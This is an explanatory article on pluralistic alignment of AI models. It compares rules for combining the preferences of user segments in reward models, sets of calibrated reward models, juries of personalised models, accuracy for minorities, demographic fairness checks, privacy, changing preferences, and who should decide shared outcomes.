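They first tested a single reward model without such a rule on two groups of simulated users. When the groups were equally large, the model predicted 67 percent of the first group's choices and 70 percent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72 percent of its choices but only 42 percent of the minority's.

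Their method then beat the starting model in 57.5 percent of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 60.0 percent judged by the second's. A single reward model trained on equal numbers from each group won 56.0 and 52.0 percent. In this test, the method helped the second group without hurting the first, although GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the responses.

Chidambaram and colleagues use the regret rule to merge EM-DPO's segment models into one. Their algorithm starts by weighting the segments equally, trains a single model, and then raises the weights of the segments with the most regret. On the poll data from four countries, the single model's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a pooled model. On the personality data, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14.

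These figures cover only the segments that EM-DPO found, and the utilities come from its own models. The personality data contained three types of user, but the results list four segments, so the algorithm seems to have split at least one type.

The worst-off rule has another problem when utilities are learned from choices. Adding 5 to all of B's utilities wouldn't change any prediction about B's choices, because the predictions depend only on differences between utilities. But it would make the worst-off rule pick medium answers instead of short ones. The average and regret rules would still pick the same styles, although they too work only if a unit of utility means the same in both segments.

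### How the analyst's segments change the winner

Now suppose an analyst splits A into two equal segments, A1 and A2, without any change in residents' preferences. Both segments love long answers, but A1 minds short ones much less than A2 does.

| | A1 (35%) | A2 (35%) | B (30%) | Average | Worst-off segment | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 10 | 10 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 | **4** |
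| Medium answers | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5.8 | **3** | 5 |
| Short answers | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4.0 | 1 | 9 |

The worst-off rule now picks medium answers instead of short ones, and the regret rule picks long answers instead of medium ones. If the analyst merges everyone into one segment, all three rules pick long answers and B loses all protection.

The average doesn't change because it weights segments by their size. The other two rules ignore size, so if an analyst splits off a segment with 1 percent of residents, that segment can determine the outcome. Since choice data often can't settle how many segments there are, an analyst may be able to pick a defensible number that produces the result they want. The city could guard against this by fixing the method in advance and publishing the winner under several segmentations.

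### Sets of reward models without segments

Halpern and colleagues' pairwise calibration avoids assigning anyone to a segment. It calls for a small set of reward models whose votes on each pair of answers split as people's do. Let p be the share of people who prefer the first answer and p̂ the total weight of the models that do. The calibration error is the average over pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{p} - p)^2\right]$$

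A small set can be enough, for much the same reason that a small opinion poll can represent a large country. If we drew k people at random and copied their preferences exactly, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), however large the population. With 25 people, that limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical gap of at most 10 percentage points.

Nobody can observe people's full preferences, though. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, so they train the models one at a time, each on the error the earlier ones leave. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the split among annotators better than any single model that always picks a definite winner could. But the method needs several people to judge each pair.

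Besides showing residents both a long and a short answer, the city could let them choose a model, or it could draw one at random for each request. If 70 percent of the models favour long answers and the rest short ones, drawing at random gives members of B short answers 30 percent of the time instead of never. But it gives members of A short answers just as often, and average utility falls from 7.0 to 6.1.

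The developer still has some power over whose preferences count. Halpern and colleagues show that removing models that disagree unusually often with the population reduces calibration only slightly. Removing them could keep out extreme views, but it could also exclude a small minority whose preferences are merely uncommon.

### Juries of personalised models

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) keeps a model of each person and makes shared decisions by a vote among the models. It first learns a few shared reward functions and each person's weights on them, as LoRe does. For each decision, a language model proposes several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.

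Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first-place votes. Near-copies of an answer don't affect the winner under this rule, but they can under the Borda count, which pooled training follows.

To keep the system from locking in old values, the developer regularly recruits new people, fits their weights from a few choices, and retires the longest-serving jurors. Longer terms allow a larger jury but make it more out of date. If public values move by at most δ between rounds of recruitment and jurors serve for ω rounds, the time since jurors were recruited adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 to the gap between the jury and the public. But the shared reward functions stay fixed, so new jurors can't express a concern that those functions don't capture.

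Freedman tested the pipeline on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with moral priorities set by hand. Juries of 30 voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. With mixed juries, they agreed in only one of three. On gender equality, the mixed jury usually elected one answer under instant-runoff voting and a different one under the Borda count.

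Whoever chooses the jurors, the candidate answers and the voting rule can therefore still shape the result. But outsiders can inspect the list of jurors and the voting rule, and rerun the vote with different ones. This is easier than examining the effects of pooling inside a reward model.

### When a small group gets a worse model

A personalised reward model, which takes account of who is choosing, may still serve minorities less well because most of its training data reflects common preferences. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on two datasets arranged to contain minorities. A personalised model predicted 89.3 percent of the majority's choices and 70.3 percent of the minority's on one dataset, and 78.4 and 69.7 percent on the other.

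Further training on only a minority's choices raised accuracy for minorities to 86.7 and 82.7 percent, but lowered it for the majority to 74.5 and 49.4 percent.

PAFO is designed to keep some of the benefit without the damage. It trains a specialist model for each group, then trains one shared model to reproduce each specialist's predictions for that group. The shared model reached 75.0 and 74.5 percent for minorities and did slightly better than the original personalised model for the majority.

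That is only about a third of what the minority specialists gained. Sending each user to the right specialist would help more, but the system would have to know each user's group. PAFO also needs group labels during training, and a developer who inferred them from choices might miss the small groups that need help. A segment's model can also serve the segment's members badly by exaggerating what they want, as the models of annotators' views on sexism did.

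### Why demographic data still matter

Attributes that barely predict an individual's choices can still help show who gets worse service. Suppose an assistant matches 90 percent of all choices, but only 72 percent of those made by the tenth of users who are over 65. The overall figure hides this gap, and figures for each inferred segment could hide it too if older users are spread across all the segments.

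Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, found a gap of this kind. They showed 1,000 people pairs of similar comments about different groups and asked whether a moderator should treat both comments the same way. Answers varied with age, politics and education. When the researchers trained a separate model on each demographic group's answers, the models all tended to predict the same groups better, such as people aged 38 and over, and usually didn't predict their own group best. Giving every group its own model wouldn't have fixed the gap, and the researchers couldn't have found it without demographic data.

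An ensemble that weighted each demographic group's model equally did better for people in several groups at once than a single model that weighted each annotator equally.

### Privacy and changing preferences

A person's segment can reveal something they never disclosed. The survey segments that Sorensen and colleagues inferred split largely along ideological lines, so anyone who saw a respondent's segment could make a good guess at their politics. Sorensen and colleagues say that assigning people to segments may expose less than writing a profile of each person. They also suggest letting people edit their profiles or write them from scratch.

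Fairness checks create their own privacy risk because they require demographic data. A developer could reduce this risk by running the checks on paid volunteers and keeping that data out of the live system.

A model can also keep someone in a segment after their preferences change. Suppose the passenger took the cheap train on 15 of 20 trips as a student. The odds are now about 20 million to 1 that she is a saver. If she gets a job and starts choosing like the other segment, it will take about 21 more trips before the model gives that segment the higher probability. If the model instead reduces the weight of every past choice by 10 percent each time she makes a new one, about 5 trips are enough. But this also makes the estimates noisier for people whose preferences haven't changed.

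The assistant can make the trap worse by treating its own bookings as her choices. Each cheap train it books without asking would then increase the odds that she is a saver fivefold, even though she didn't choose the train. It should update only on decisions she made herself.

Even without this error, a system that keeps serving people's existing preferences may strengthen them. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation could reinforce biases and create echo chambers, and give this as a reason to keep the number of reward models small. A pooled model isn't neutral either, because it shows everyone what the majority likes. An assistant could occasionally offer an option that another segment prefers, and explain why. Sorensen and colleagues hope that people could also use a profile of their own values to decide which ones to keep.

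### Who should decide

In personal matters, an assistant has strong reason to follow the person's own preferences. The passenger makes the journey and pays for it, and she usually knows more about her life than the assistant. If she asks for the direct train, she should get it, even if the model assigns a 99 percent probability to her being a saver.

The main objection to relying on her preferences is that they may come from habit, a lack of alternatives or the assistant's own earlier suggestions. That is a good reason to show her other options and ask again, but a weaker reason to overrule her, because the developer may also be wrong about what is good for her.

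When a decision affects other people, one user's preferences can't settle it. A website's rule for removing comments determines what thousands of people can read and write, and a user who enjoys insults has no special claim to set it. A majority of annotators has no special claim either, because they may not be among the people affected. Freedman argues that a jury should represent the people a decision affects, and that those people should be able to audit and dispute how the system combines their preferences. Halpern and colleagues argue that on highly contested issues, a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than reflecting the population's views.

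A majority can still outvote a minority in a public procedure, so the procedure needs limits on what a majority may impose. It is also doubtful that a model's vote carries the authority of the person it represents. Even in Freedman's simulation, the personal models ordered 9 to 14 percent of pairs differently from the simulated people they represented. A real juror can also change her mind after hearing an argument, while her reward model's votes stay the same. Simulated juries may be acceptable for thousands of routine decisions if real people choose the rules and can overturn the results.

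People who accept both principles can still disagree about what counts as a personal matter. A user who wants news summaries that leave out one political party is choosing what she reads, but the same request from millions of people affects everyone's politics. One workable approach is to set limits through a public procedure and let each user choose freely within them. In the city's case, residents could decide together which facts the chatbot must always include, and each could choose how long the answers should be.
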